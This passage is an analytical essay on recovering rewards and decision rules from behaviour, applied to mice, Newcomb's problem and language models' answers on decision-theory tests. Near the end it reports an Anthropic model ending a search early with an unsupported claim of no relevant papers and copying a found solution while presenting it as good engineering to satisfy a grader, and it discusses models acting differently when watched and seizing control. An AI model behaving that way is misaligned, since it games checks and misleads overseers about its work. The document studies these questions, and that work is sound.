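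The restriction can also turn out to be false. If the mouse pressed the left lever 73% of the time in the left room but only half the time in the right room, no reward on states would fit its behavior, because each lever leads to the same place from both rooms. Pressing the left lever equally often in both rooms would not show that the restriction is true, since a mouse that likes pressing that lever could do the same.

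### When the observer can recover the reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much remains unknown without a restriction. We can choose any numbers v(s) as the long-run values of the states, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy of a soft planner. With the unit of reward used above, it is

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

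where π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s. The two explanations of the mouse differ only in v. The policy does not separate the reward the agent gets now from the value of where the action leads.

If we set every v(s) to 0, the formula reduces to log π(a | s), which rewards the agent more for the actions it takes more often. This is a graded version of the reward for the observed action, and it has the same defect. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that when a learning algorithm may use any reward on states and actions, it can recover one that merely encourages copying the demonstrator. In several experiments, agents trained on such a reward failed when the environment changed. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict the reward to states. They prove that the recovered reward remains correct under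 new transition probabilities if the true reward also depends only on states and the original environment meets a condition they call decomposability.

Cao and colleagues find that, on some readings, this condition is not enough. If an agent has only one available action, for example, an observer learns nothing from its choices, however varied the transitions are. The exact condition concerns functions that assign a number to each state. For some of these functions, the expected number at the next step is the same whichever action the agent takes, and this holds from every state. If a reward on states fits the agent's choices, the observer can recover it up to an added constant if and only if every function with this property is constant.

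The condition fails, for example, for an animal that alternates between day rooms and night rooms whatever it does. We can add an amount c to the reward in every day room and subtract c/γ in every night room. The changes cancel over each pair of steps, so the animal behaves as before, and we cannot compare how much it likes day rooms with how much it likes night rooms. In the lever example, the mouse can choose which room comes next, so only a constant function has the property and the condition holds.

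Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer design the environments. They assume an agent that always acts optimally and whose reward depends on the state. The observer first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. For each other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that state's reward lies between the other two. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The resulting reward function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, unless the agent values all states equally, in which case it may behave in any way.

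An observer of Newcomb's problem could use this procedure to measure the agent's rewards before knowing its decision rule, because CDT and EDT recommend the same choices in such gambles. If those rewards do not depend on the act itself, the agent's choice in Newcomb's problem can then count as evidence about its rule.

### Recovering rewards that do depend on the action

An observer who allows rewards on actions can still narrow down the reward function by assuming that it stays the same when something else changes. In the lever example, we could swap the wiring so that the left lever leads to the right room. We could also keep the original wiring, tell the mouse in advance how many steps it has, and watch its last press, after which it has no steps left to spend in either room.

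| What the mouse likes | Left-lever presses, original wiring | Left-lever presses, swapped wiring | Left-lever presses, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, worth 2 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Left lever, worth 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |

If the mouse values the room at a and the lever at b, the left lever is worth b + 0.5a more than the other lever under the original wiring and b − 0.5a more under the swapped wiring. The observer can solve for a and b from these two differences, just as two switching points gave the weight on the evidence and the act bonus in Newcomb's problem.

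Cao and colleagues prove in general that behavior in two environments, or from two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors, determines a reward on states and actions up to a constant if the two environments or agents differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that when only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for recovering a reward on states from a single agent. Assuming that the reward does not depend on the action can therefore replace observing a second agent.

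Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with a fixed number of steps, as in the table's last column, and assume a soft planner and actions whose results are certain. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the observer can recover rewards on both, given enough steps, exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common divisor greater than 1. A place where the agent can stay put is enough, because staying put is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to learn what a mouse values to build a maze in which it can remain still. The method assumes that the reward stays the same until the end, so a mouse that came to like the left lever more as time ran out would mislead the observer.

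*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the basic ambiguity persists in much more general spaces of states and actions, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards in situations the agent never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the original ambiguity result to 2002 work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and gives an equivalent condition for recovering rewards on states.

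*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that vary over time, and narrows them down by assuming that they change infrequently or are combinations of a few features. Neither assumption would distinguish the two explanations in the lever example, because in both the reward never changes and depends on a single feature, either the room or the lever.

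### What does not carry over to Newcomb's problem

All these results assume a planner, and restricting rewards to states does not remove the need for that assumption. The restriction excludes a reward for the observed action, but it allows a reward of 0 everywhere, which fits any policy if the planner may ignore rewards. Negating a reward on states gives another reward on states, so the ambiguity about signs also remains. The restriction can help to identify a decision rule only if the observer already has a short list of rules.

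The transition probabilities raise a further difficulty. Cao and colleagues note that an observer can estimate them by counting how often each action leads to each next state. Suppose the observer does this for many rounds of Newcomb's problem and treats "standing in front of the boxes" as the state. One-boxing leads to a million 99% of the time, so a planner that maximizes expected reward with these frequencies takes one box. But EDT uses these same frequencies as its probabilities, so the observer would assume EDT without noticing and describe a one-boxer as an ordinary agent that wants money. An agent that followed CDT and wanted only money would seem to have a strange liking for taking both boxes.

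In some versions of Newcomb's problem, the transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy, which a standard Markov decision process does not allow. Suppose the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box, but not what it will do this time, and fills the opaque box equally often. If the agent takes one box 90% of the time, the opaque box is full 90% of the time, whichever act the agent performs. If the agent starts taking one box only 10% of the time, the probability that the opaque box is full also falls to 10%.

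Similar problems arise when the environment contains other agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another's policy, and tries only to find a reward function that preserves the responding player's best responses. Even that can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

Finally, the description of a state may include the act. A reward on states can then make holding both boxes less attractive than holding one, so an agent that follows CDT can take one box because it prefers the resulting state. In the lever example, the state could record which lever the mouse pressed last. "In the left room, having pressed the left lever" would then be a single state, which the mouse could like because of the room or because of the lever. Swapping the wiring would produce new states, such as "in the right room, having pressed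 the left lever". After the first press, the two wirings would have no states in common, so the mouse's behaviour under one would no longer restrict how the observer could explain its behaviour under the other.

Assuming that utility depends only on outcomes is therefore stronger than assuming that reward depends only on states. To rule out a liking for one-boxing, the observer has to assume that the agent values only certain features of a state, such as how much money the agent has, and ignores others, such as how many boxes it is holding.

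## What language models' choices and stated reasons show

A language model can explain its choices in writing, and it can answer the same question hundreds of times, in as many versions as needed. Researchers have used both abilities to study how models handle Newcomb-like problems. Their results rule out some pairs of decision rule and utility function, but fewer than the models' fluent explanations suggest.

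### DTBench

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test capabilities and have correct answers. They ask, for example, what CDT recommends in a given scenario, and random guessing would get 40% right. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no correct answer.

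In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores also tended to agree with EDT more often in their answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found the same pattern when it tested Claude Opus 4.7 and reported it again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a single model. Capability scores and agreement with EDT also rose when a model used more computation on its answers.

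Members of the DTBench team point out, in comments on the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that FDT nearly always agrees with EDT on these questions. The answers therefore don't establish that models come to follow EDT as they improve. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. In another test, reported in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT 100 times out of 100.

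In one case where Mythos 5 rejected EDT's answer, a blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends a letter demanding $100 million in only two situations. Either there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or there is a scandal that will cost $150 million and the recipient will refuse. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent that receives the letter pays. Mythos 5 refused, on the grounds that paying cannot change whether there is a scandal.

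If these answers show what Mythos 5 would actually do, they are evidence against EDT with a desire for money alone, but not against CDT with act bonuses. A CDT agent that likes taking one box and cooperating with its copies would give the same answers as EDT and FDT in those problems. It would also refuse to pay the blackmailer, because neither preference gives it a reason to pay. Anthropic suggests that the model's answers may show a trend towards FDT, but they also fit this CDT agent.

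### Why a professed attitude is not a choice

A model that answers "one box" receives no money and gives none up. It only writes an answer, which it may choose for how a reader or grader will judge it. In the blackmail case, Mythos 5 recognised the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and wrote "The expected answer: No." An agent with any decision rule could give that answer if it wanted a good mark.

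Asking a model what somebody else should do can help separate the two explanations. If the question states that Alice wants only money, the model's own liking for one-boxing has no bearing on what she should do. If the model still recommends that she take one box, the advice is hard to explain by CDT and that liking. But people can recommend one theory and act on another, so to infer the model's own rule from its advice, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, in this case that the model is sincere and knows how it makes decisions.

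Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice is writing will teach an agent to behave in line with CDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as agreement with CDT, but someone who rejects CDT might also think the assistant need not warn her. The DTBench team counted 16 answers to questions of this kind among those in which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT.

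A model may give EDT's answer because it misunderstands CDT. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, reports 5,760 answers from 15 models to 64 Newcomb-like problems. On average, 84% of the attitudes favoured EDT. But the models answered 93.8% of the questions about EDT correctly and only 48.7% of those about CDT. Giving the one-boxing answer to every question would raise accuracy on the EDT questions and lower it on the CDT questions. On DTBench, however, the models that understand the theories best lean most towards EDT, so confusion about CDT can't be the whole explanation.

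### Cutting the prize to $1,001

We learn more by changing the problem and seeing whether the answer changes with it. For *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a blogger asked seven models in early 2026 for their answers to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The blogger then asked whether the answer would change if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of a million. With a 99% predictor, an EDT agent that values every dollar equally should switch:

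One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,001 + 0.01 × 0 = 990.99

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 2,001 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,010.01

One-boxing is now better only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

DeepSeek V3.2 did this calculation and switched to two boxes. Kimi K2.5 also switched, and Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer. Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 still chose one box, although Gemini became much less confident. Grok 4 also stayed with one box, even though it did the same calculation as DeepSeek and got the same two values.

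If Grok believed the figures in its sum, neither EDT nor FDT can explain its answer with a desire for money alone, since both give the same two values. Either EDT or CDT could explain the answer if an act bonus were added. Under EDT, the bonus for one-boxing has to exceed only $1,010.01 − $990.99 = $19.02. Under CDT, it has to exceed $1,000, as in the original problem.

DeepSeek's two answers, to take one box when the opaque prize is a million and both when it is $1,001, also rule out a CDT agent with a constant bonus. According to our switching-point equation, the size of the opaque prize makes no difference to such an agent. An EDT agent with no bonus would give the same two answers as DeepSeek.

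This inference again assumes that every dollar has the same value. Suppose instead that a CDT agent's utility is the square root of its money, and that it is 99% sure the opaque box is full. It will take one box only if its bonus for doing so is more than about 0.8 units in the original problem and more than about 13.3 units in the cheaper one. With a bonus of 5 units, it would take one box in the original problem and both boxes in the cheaper one, as DeepSeek did.

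The models that kept choosing one box may have been repeating a familiar answer regardless of the payoffs, since their training text presumably includes many discussions that favour one-boxing. For Grok, we find this at least as plausible as a preference for one-boxing, because Grok's own calculation favoured taking both boxes. If the problem were disguised, an answer drawn from familiar text might disappear, while a real preference for leaving money behind should remain.

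The models may also have assumed a perfect predictor, since the blogger's questions did not specify its accuracy. Claude wrote that one-boxing still wins because it yields $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct only if the predictor almost never errs. If Claude assumed this, EDT and a desire for money explain its answer without any bonus. One reader of the post suggested that language models expect perfect prediction because they know they are deterministic programs. The blogger replied that nearly all models choose their words with some randomness.

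Claude added that a model that switched to two-boxing at low stakes would not be a principled one-boxer. This is an odd principle for an EDT agent, which one-boxes only because of the expected value. It would suit an agent that values being a one-boxer, or a model repeating what people with that value write.

The test was also small and informal, as the blogger acknowledges. The models answered the second question in the same conversation as the first, so some may have chosen one box again to stay consistent with their first answer. ChatGPT's stated confidence varied between replies to the same question.

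Six models were also asked about a problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and all six said they would smoke. CDT combined with a liking for one-boxing fits the answers to both this problem and Newcomb's, because that liking is irrelevant to smoking. FDT also fits the smoking answers. So does EDT if the agent already knows how much it wants to smoke, because smoking may then give it no further evidence that it has the gene.

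Putting $500 in the opaque box would be a simple improvement. An EDT agent would then have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even with a perfect predictor. A model that understood this and still took only the opaque box would have to value that act itself at more than $500 under EDT or more than $1,000 under CDT, unless it was repeating a familiar answer.

### Cooperating with similar agents

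Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, studied the prisoner's dilemma more systematically. They told each of nine models to maximise its own points, and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. They collected ten answers from each model at each level. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator got 0.

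Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never cooperated at 100% similarity. GPT-4o, a much older model, mixed cooperation and defection throughout. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

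A constant bonus for cooperating cannot explain the six models' choices. Defecting gains a player 1 point whatever the other agent does, so a CDT agent's beliefs about the other agent don't affect its choice. At every level of similarity, it defects if the bonus is below 1 point and cooperates if it is above 1. Ordinary altruism also cannot explain them, because cooperating gives the other agent 2 extra points whatever the similarity. An agent that values those points at more than half as much as its own therefore cooperates even at 0% similarity.

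EDT can explain the change. In Daley and Sadowski's model, with the stated similarity s in place of α, cooperating leads by

s × (2 − 1) − (1 − s) × 1 = 2s − 1

so an EDT agent that wants only points cooperates when the similarity is above 50%.

But a CDT agent's bonus for cooperating can depend on who its partner is. If it values cooperating with an agent of similarity s at 2s points, cooperating again leads by 2s − 1. Such a preference is plausible, since Kundu and colleagues cite research in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, and Alger and Weibull's moral weight k may be higher within one's own group.

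Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs, which tests the similarity bonus. They used five of the models, including Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma from the group of six. The table shows the similarity above which each of three kinds of agent would cooperate. The last is a CDT agent that cares about the other agent's points and values each one at s of its own points.

| Game | Cost of cooperating | Benefit to the other agent | EDT, wants only points | CDT, bonus of 2s | CDT, cares about similar agents |
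|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All payoffs × 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% | never | 50% |
| All payoffs × 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | never | 50% |
| Mutual cooperation pays 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Mutual cooperation pays 10 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Multiplying the payoffs made no qualitative difference to the models' choices. When mutual cooperation earned 5 or 10 points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. These results are good evidence against a bonus that depends on similarity alone, at least for these three models.

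The models' choices are not evidence against a concern for similar agents. An agent with that concern cooperates when the similarity s times the benefit to the other agent exceeds the cost to itself, which is also EDT's condition for cooperating in all five games. Hamilton's rule, which predicts when animals will help their relatives, is the same condition with relatedness in place of similarity. Alger and Weibull's utility function also gives these thresholds if k equals s.

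An experimenter could separate concern for similar agents from EDT by letting the model give up 1 point so that a similar agent gets 2, with the other agent having nothing to decide. An EDT agent that wanted only points for itself would refuse, because giving would be no evidence that it would receive anything. An agent that cared about similar agents would give up the point whenever s was above 50%.

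Other results in the study suggest that some models respond to the word "similar" as well as to the evidence. An EDT agent should treat "30% different" just like "70% similar". But when the prompts described differences instead of similarities, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, though Gemini's choices hardly changed. In another test, the similarity score came from coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these scores as noise, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

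Matching coin tosses are not evidence that two agents will make matching decisions, so this behaviour looks more like a preference for cooperating with anything described as similar. However, these prompts also stated that the other agent's decision-making was similar to that degree. An EDT agent that believed the statement and ignored where the score came from would cooperate too.

Neither explanation easily accounts for how some models played a three-player game. The threshold for cooperating was again 50%, both under EDT with a desire for points and under a concern for similar agents. Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. Either they made mistakes because the calculation was harder than in the two-player game, or their behaviour in the two-player game did not come from a general rule.

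### The reasons the models gave

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. "Superrationality", the argument that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, became more common as similarity rose and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

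Several models wrote out the EDT calculation. At both 20% and 60% similarity, Gemini worked out that cooperating has the higher expected payoff only above 50%, so it defected in the first case and cooperated in the second. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned as a CDT agent does against its copy. At 100% similarity, it accepted that both players would reason alike but concluded that both would therefore defect, since defecting is better whatever the other player does.

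Claude Haiku used both arguments. At 80% similarity, it sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At 100%, where the evidence for cooperating should be strongest, it appealed to dominance and defected. Neither CDT nor EDT produces this pattern with a fixed bonus, and a bonus for cooperating with similar agents would have to disappear at 100% similarity. It seems more likely that the prompt affects which argument the model uses.

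If we take the reasoning at face value, the six models are closer to EDT or FDT than to CDT with a concern for similar agents. They wrote about their own points and the chance of a match, whereas an agent with that concern should mention what the other agent gets.

### Training Kimi to defect against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports an experiment that changed Kimi K2.6's behaviour through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did in its more successful attempts. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

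In each round of training, Kimi answered the same prompt 16 times. The researchers graded every answer by its average score against the other 15. Suppose 8 of the answers cooperate and 8 defect:

Each cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07

Each defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

The training strengthens answers that score above the group's average of 0.5, so it favours defection, even though a group that always cooperated would score 1 and one that always defected would score 0. Anthropic mentions a more general version of this argument, that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT because it selects acts that cause high rewards.

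After 70 rounds, Kimi's answers to abstract questions had also changed. In 1,000 samples, it named CDT as the correct decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The net change was 22 answers, or about 32% of those that had agreed only with EDT.

The reward depended only on the act, so the training could have taught Kimi either to reason by CDT or to like defecting. An EDT agent defects against an exact copy if it values defecting in itself at more than 1 point. The abstract answers count against a mere liking for defection, since liking defection gives no additional reason to think CDT correct.

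But they do not establish that Kimi now follows CDT, because reinforcement learning strengthens the whole text of a successful answer, including the argument before the choice. Kimi may have learned to write arguments for CDT more readily when asked about decision theory, regardless of what produces its choices elsewhere.

Kimi's new opinion also depended on the question's wording. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy is irrational. After training, it agreed 18 times out of 20. Yet when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training. In its written reasoning, it came to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational.

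The experiment shows that such an effect is possible, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in ordinary training. Developers are unlikely to train a model directly on dilemmas against a copy of itself, and the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied settings.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the choices

Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini cooperated more with agents more similar to itself even when asked to decide without writing out its reasoning, so written reasoning cannot be the only source of the pattern. It may still contribute, because Gemini switched from defection to cooperation most sharply when it reasoned longest, as the calculation implies it should.

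Anthropic has looked for motives that a model leaves out of its text, using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Mythos 5 had instructions to search a knowledge base exhaustively, but it made one search, declared that there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, the units of text a model works with, although the model had 2.43 million left. In a long programming session, the descriptions mentioned tiredness when the model decided to stop. The model's text gave neither reason.

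In another case, Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a programming task in the project's records. It copied a name from the solution and justified it as reasonable and concise. The tool described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just an attempt to match the grader.

Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can include made-up claims. At best, a description shows that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the concept affected what it did. Anthropic also drew these cases from transcripts it had singled out as concerning, so we can't use them to estimate how often stated and actual reasons differ. They still make it unsafe to infer a decision rule directly from a model's explanation. A model could write out an evidential calculation but take one box because it recognised the puzzle.

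We can test whether a stated calculation produces a model's choice by changing the payoffs and checking whether the choice changes as the calculation implies it should. Grok failed this kind of test when it took one box although its own calculation favored two. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma roughly passed when the benefits of cooperation rose. But concern for similar agents would lead to the same changes as EDT, so passing does not confirm the models' written claims that they wanted only their own points. The one-sided gift would test those claims directly, because a model that gave up points to make the gift would be acting on a concern it had not mentioned in its written reasons.

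## Whether trained AI systems can be assumed to care only about outcomes

Choices alone cannot establish that an agent cares only about outcomes, but an AI system's training is also evidence. If training reliably produced systems that care only about outcomes, we could ignore the possibility that they value acts themselves and infer their decision rules from their choices. There are three arguments that it does, based on training that rewards only results, the pressure on capable systems to plan ahead, and theorems about agents that others can exploit. None of them rules out that a system values acts themselves. Developers also reward acts directly, so we cannot safely assume by default that a trained system cares only about outcomes.

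### Training that rewards only results

In many training tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether code passes its tests, and the reward doesn't depend on which acts produced that result. A system that values some act for its own sake will sometimes perform it when another act would have worked better. It then earns less reward, so training weakens the value it places on that act.

Training can remove a liking for an act only if the liking lowers reward. If an act always leads to the best result in training, a system that likes the act earns the same reward as one that wants the result. The same was true of the mouse with two levers until we swapped the wiring. Newcomb-like problems are presumably rare in ordinary training, so a liking for one-boxing would reduce a system's reward by almost nothing.

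Training that rewards only outcomes can still lead a system to value an act itself. Suppose developers train a system on Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, rewarding it with the money it receives. One-boxing earns 990,000 on average and two-boxing 11,000, so training strengthens whatever makes the system take one box. That could be evidential reasoning or a taste for one-boxing in a system that otherwise follows CDT. Alger and Weibull's populations acquired their moral weight k in much the same way. Developers therefore can't infer what the system came to value just from knowing what they rewarded.

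### Pressure towards planning

A system that works on a project for days has to choose steps by their expected results, because it can't rely on a fixed habit for every situation. Training on long tasks should therefore produce systems that represent outcomes and pursue some of them.

But a planner can also care about the steps it takes. A driver who wants to avoid toll roads can still plan a long journey well, and loses only the time that the toll roads would have saved. Likewise, an agent that values one-boxing at $5,000 never gives up more than $5,000 to do it. If much larger sums are at stake in the rest of its training, there is little pressure for it to lose this preference.

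A capable system might keep a value it places on an act itself, even if that value is an obstacle to its other goals. Richard Ngo argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the better an agent can carry out its utility function, the more it values keeping that function. This should apply to values placed on acts too. If a system cares about being honest, turning itself into one that lies whenever lying works would usually be a loss by its own standards.

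### Coherence arguments and Hammond's axiom

The most general argument does not depend on how developers train a system. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that strong optimisation should remove wasteful behaviour, so advanced agents will appear to maximise expected utility. Ngo illustrates such waste with a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up $150 poorer in the same place.

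The argument draws on theorems such as the one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never form a cycle, and they don't change abruptly when probabilities change slightly. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one also doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

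The economist Peter Hammond derived a similar result in 1988 from an explicit axiom about consequences. His paper opens by calling the idea that acts are valued by their consequences an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern normative decision theory, as quoted by the philosopher Isaac Levi. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posts a plain-language summary of the paper. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond praised it.

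Hammond represents a decision as a tree. Some branching points are choices, some are chance events with known probabilities, and some reveal an unknown state. Each path ends in a consequence. A decision rule makes at least one option acceptable at each choice point. The consequentialism axiom requires acceptable behaviour to lead to the same consequences in any two trees that make the same consequences achievable, even if the trees differ in shape. A consistency axiom requires the same options to be acceptable at a choice point whether the tree starts there or the agent arrives there later. The rule must also cover every logically possible finite tree. An agent satisfies these requirements and a continuity condition exactly when it maximises expected utility.

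The Allais gambles show how the axioms work. Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is numbered 12–100. If it is, the agent receives $1 million in one tree and nothing in the other. If it isn't, the agent chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The agent faces the same options at this point in both trees, so consistency requires the same choice. Consequentialism also requires choosing before the draw to lead to the same consequences as choosing after it. An agent that prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D, but most people do not.

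All this assumes that "$0" is the same consequence in every gamble, which the axiom does not specify. According to Grilo's summary, the consequence has to include anything that ought to affect the decision, such as regret and even the decision process. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, similarly refers to "normatively relevant consequences", which determine whether a decision is acceptable. If an agent cares about how it gets a million, "a million from taking one box" can be such a consequence.

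Allowing consequences that include the act also weakens the theorem, because some of the decision trees that the rule has to cover would then be as impossible as the acts that Savage's theory would require. An observer can keep the theorem's full strength by excluding the act from the consequences, but that assumes the agent doesn't care about acts, which the theorem has not shown.

Even an agent that wants only money can satisfy Hammond's axioms and follow either EDT or CDT, because the axioms don't determine which decision tree to use for a problem. If the tree for Newcomb's problem gives a 99% chance of the million after one-boxing and a 1% chance after two-boxing, one-boxing maximises expected utility, which is EDT's answer. If the tree gives the full box the same probability after both acts, two-boxing maximises expected utility, which is CDT's answer.

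### What an agent has to be coherent about

Ngo's essay defends an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function. For example, the traveller who went in a circle may have wanted a round trip. If utility depends on the whole history of the world, we can assign the highest utility to only the histories in which the agent does what it did. This applies the crude method of giving utility 1 to the chosen act to a lifetime of choices.

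The argument rules out more behaviour if utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment, since a traveller who pays to return to the same state has wasted money. Ngo replies that no coherence theorem requires utility to take this form, and that many sensible goals don't fit it. For example, an author might want someone to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules also care about the course of events, and that almost everyone does so to some extent.

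Ngo adds that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller is older and has new memories. We can call the trip wasteful only if we ignore these differences and group states by the features that people consider important. An observer of Newcomb's problem does the same when treating two outcomes as equal because they contain the same money. Ngo later became less confident that the contrast between states and histories was useful, but still stood by the essay's general argument.

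An agent can even avoid exploitation without being able to compare all its options. Suppose it can't rank a holiday against a painting, framed or unframed, but prefers the framed painting to the unframed one. It might swap the framed painting for the holiday, and then the holiday for the unframed painting. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. This policy never requires it to act against its preferences, yet no utility function represents those preferences, because they are incomplete.

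Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence still pushes agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. We think this is right about agents that waste things they value. Hammond's 2022 paper retells an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio that brings the price to $2,228.41. He then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car, which gives him a reason to change his choice. An agent that gives up $1,000 to take one box, and on reflection still values doing so at $5,000, has no such reason. Pressure towards coherence makes an agent pursue its values more consistently, but those values can include acts.

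### When developers reward acts

In one common way of training language models, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer before it has had any effect. They may mark it down for a false statement that nobody has believed, or for dangerous instructions that nobody has followed.

Developers also write principles and train their models on them. A principle such as "do not deceive the user" restricts what the model itself does, rather than requiring it to minimise deception in the world, which could require deceiving one user to stop others from lying. In this respect the principle resembles Abe's duty to keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs.

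Rewards of this kind have the form of an act bonus, but they don't necessarily produce a system that values the act. The system may instead want the raters' approval, or the good results the raters had in mind. To test this, we could offer the system two ways to reach the same result. Suppose it needs a file and can either ask the owner, who is sure to agree, or use a password it has found. Both take the same time, and nobody will learn which it used. If the system gives up a few points to ask, it cares about the means, because a system that wanted only the file or only approval would keep the points. The test works only if the system believes nobody is watching, which it has good reason to doubt during an evaluation.

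### Why a safe system might need other preferences

Some safety research aims to build AI systems that don't care only about outcomes. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. If a system cares only about some future state, people who might switch it off are an obstacle to reaching that state.

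A system that only wants humans to be in control in the future could still take control now and return it later. Byrnes therefore considers a preference that humans *remain* in control, which the system would violate as soon as it took over. We could do without this preference if we knew exactly what long-term future we wanted and how to make a system want it too, but Byrnes thinks we know neither.

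A preference about the course of events can reasonably be called a preference about consequences, since the course of events is part of the physical world. But in this broad sense taking one box is also a consequence, so the assumption that a system cares only about consequences would be useless to our observer.

A system with Byrnes's preference need not value one-boxing itself, since human control has nothing to do with the boxes. But if developers succeed in giving systems such preferences, an observer can no longer assume that they care only about final results, and has to check whether something else they value favours the act in question.

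### Agents that seek an overseer's approval

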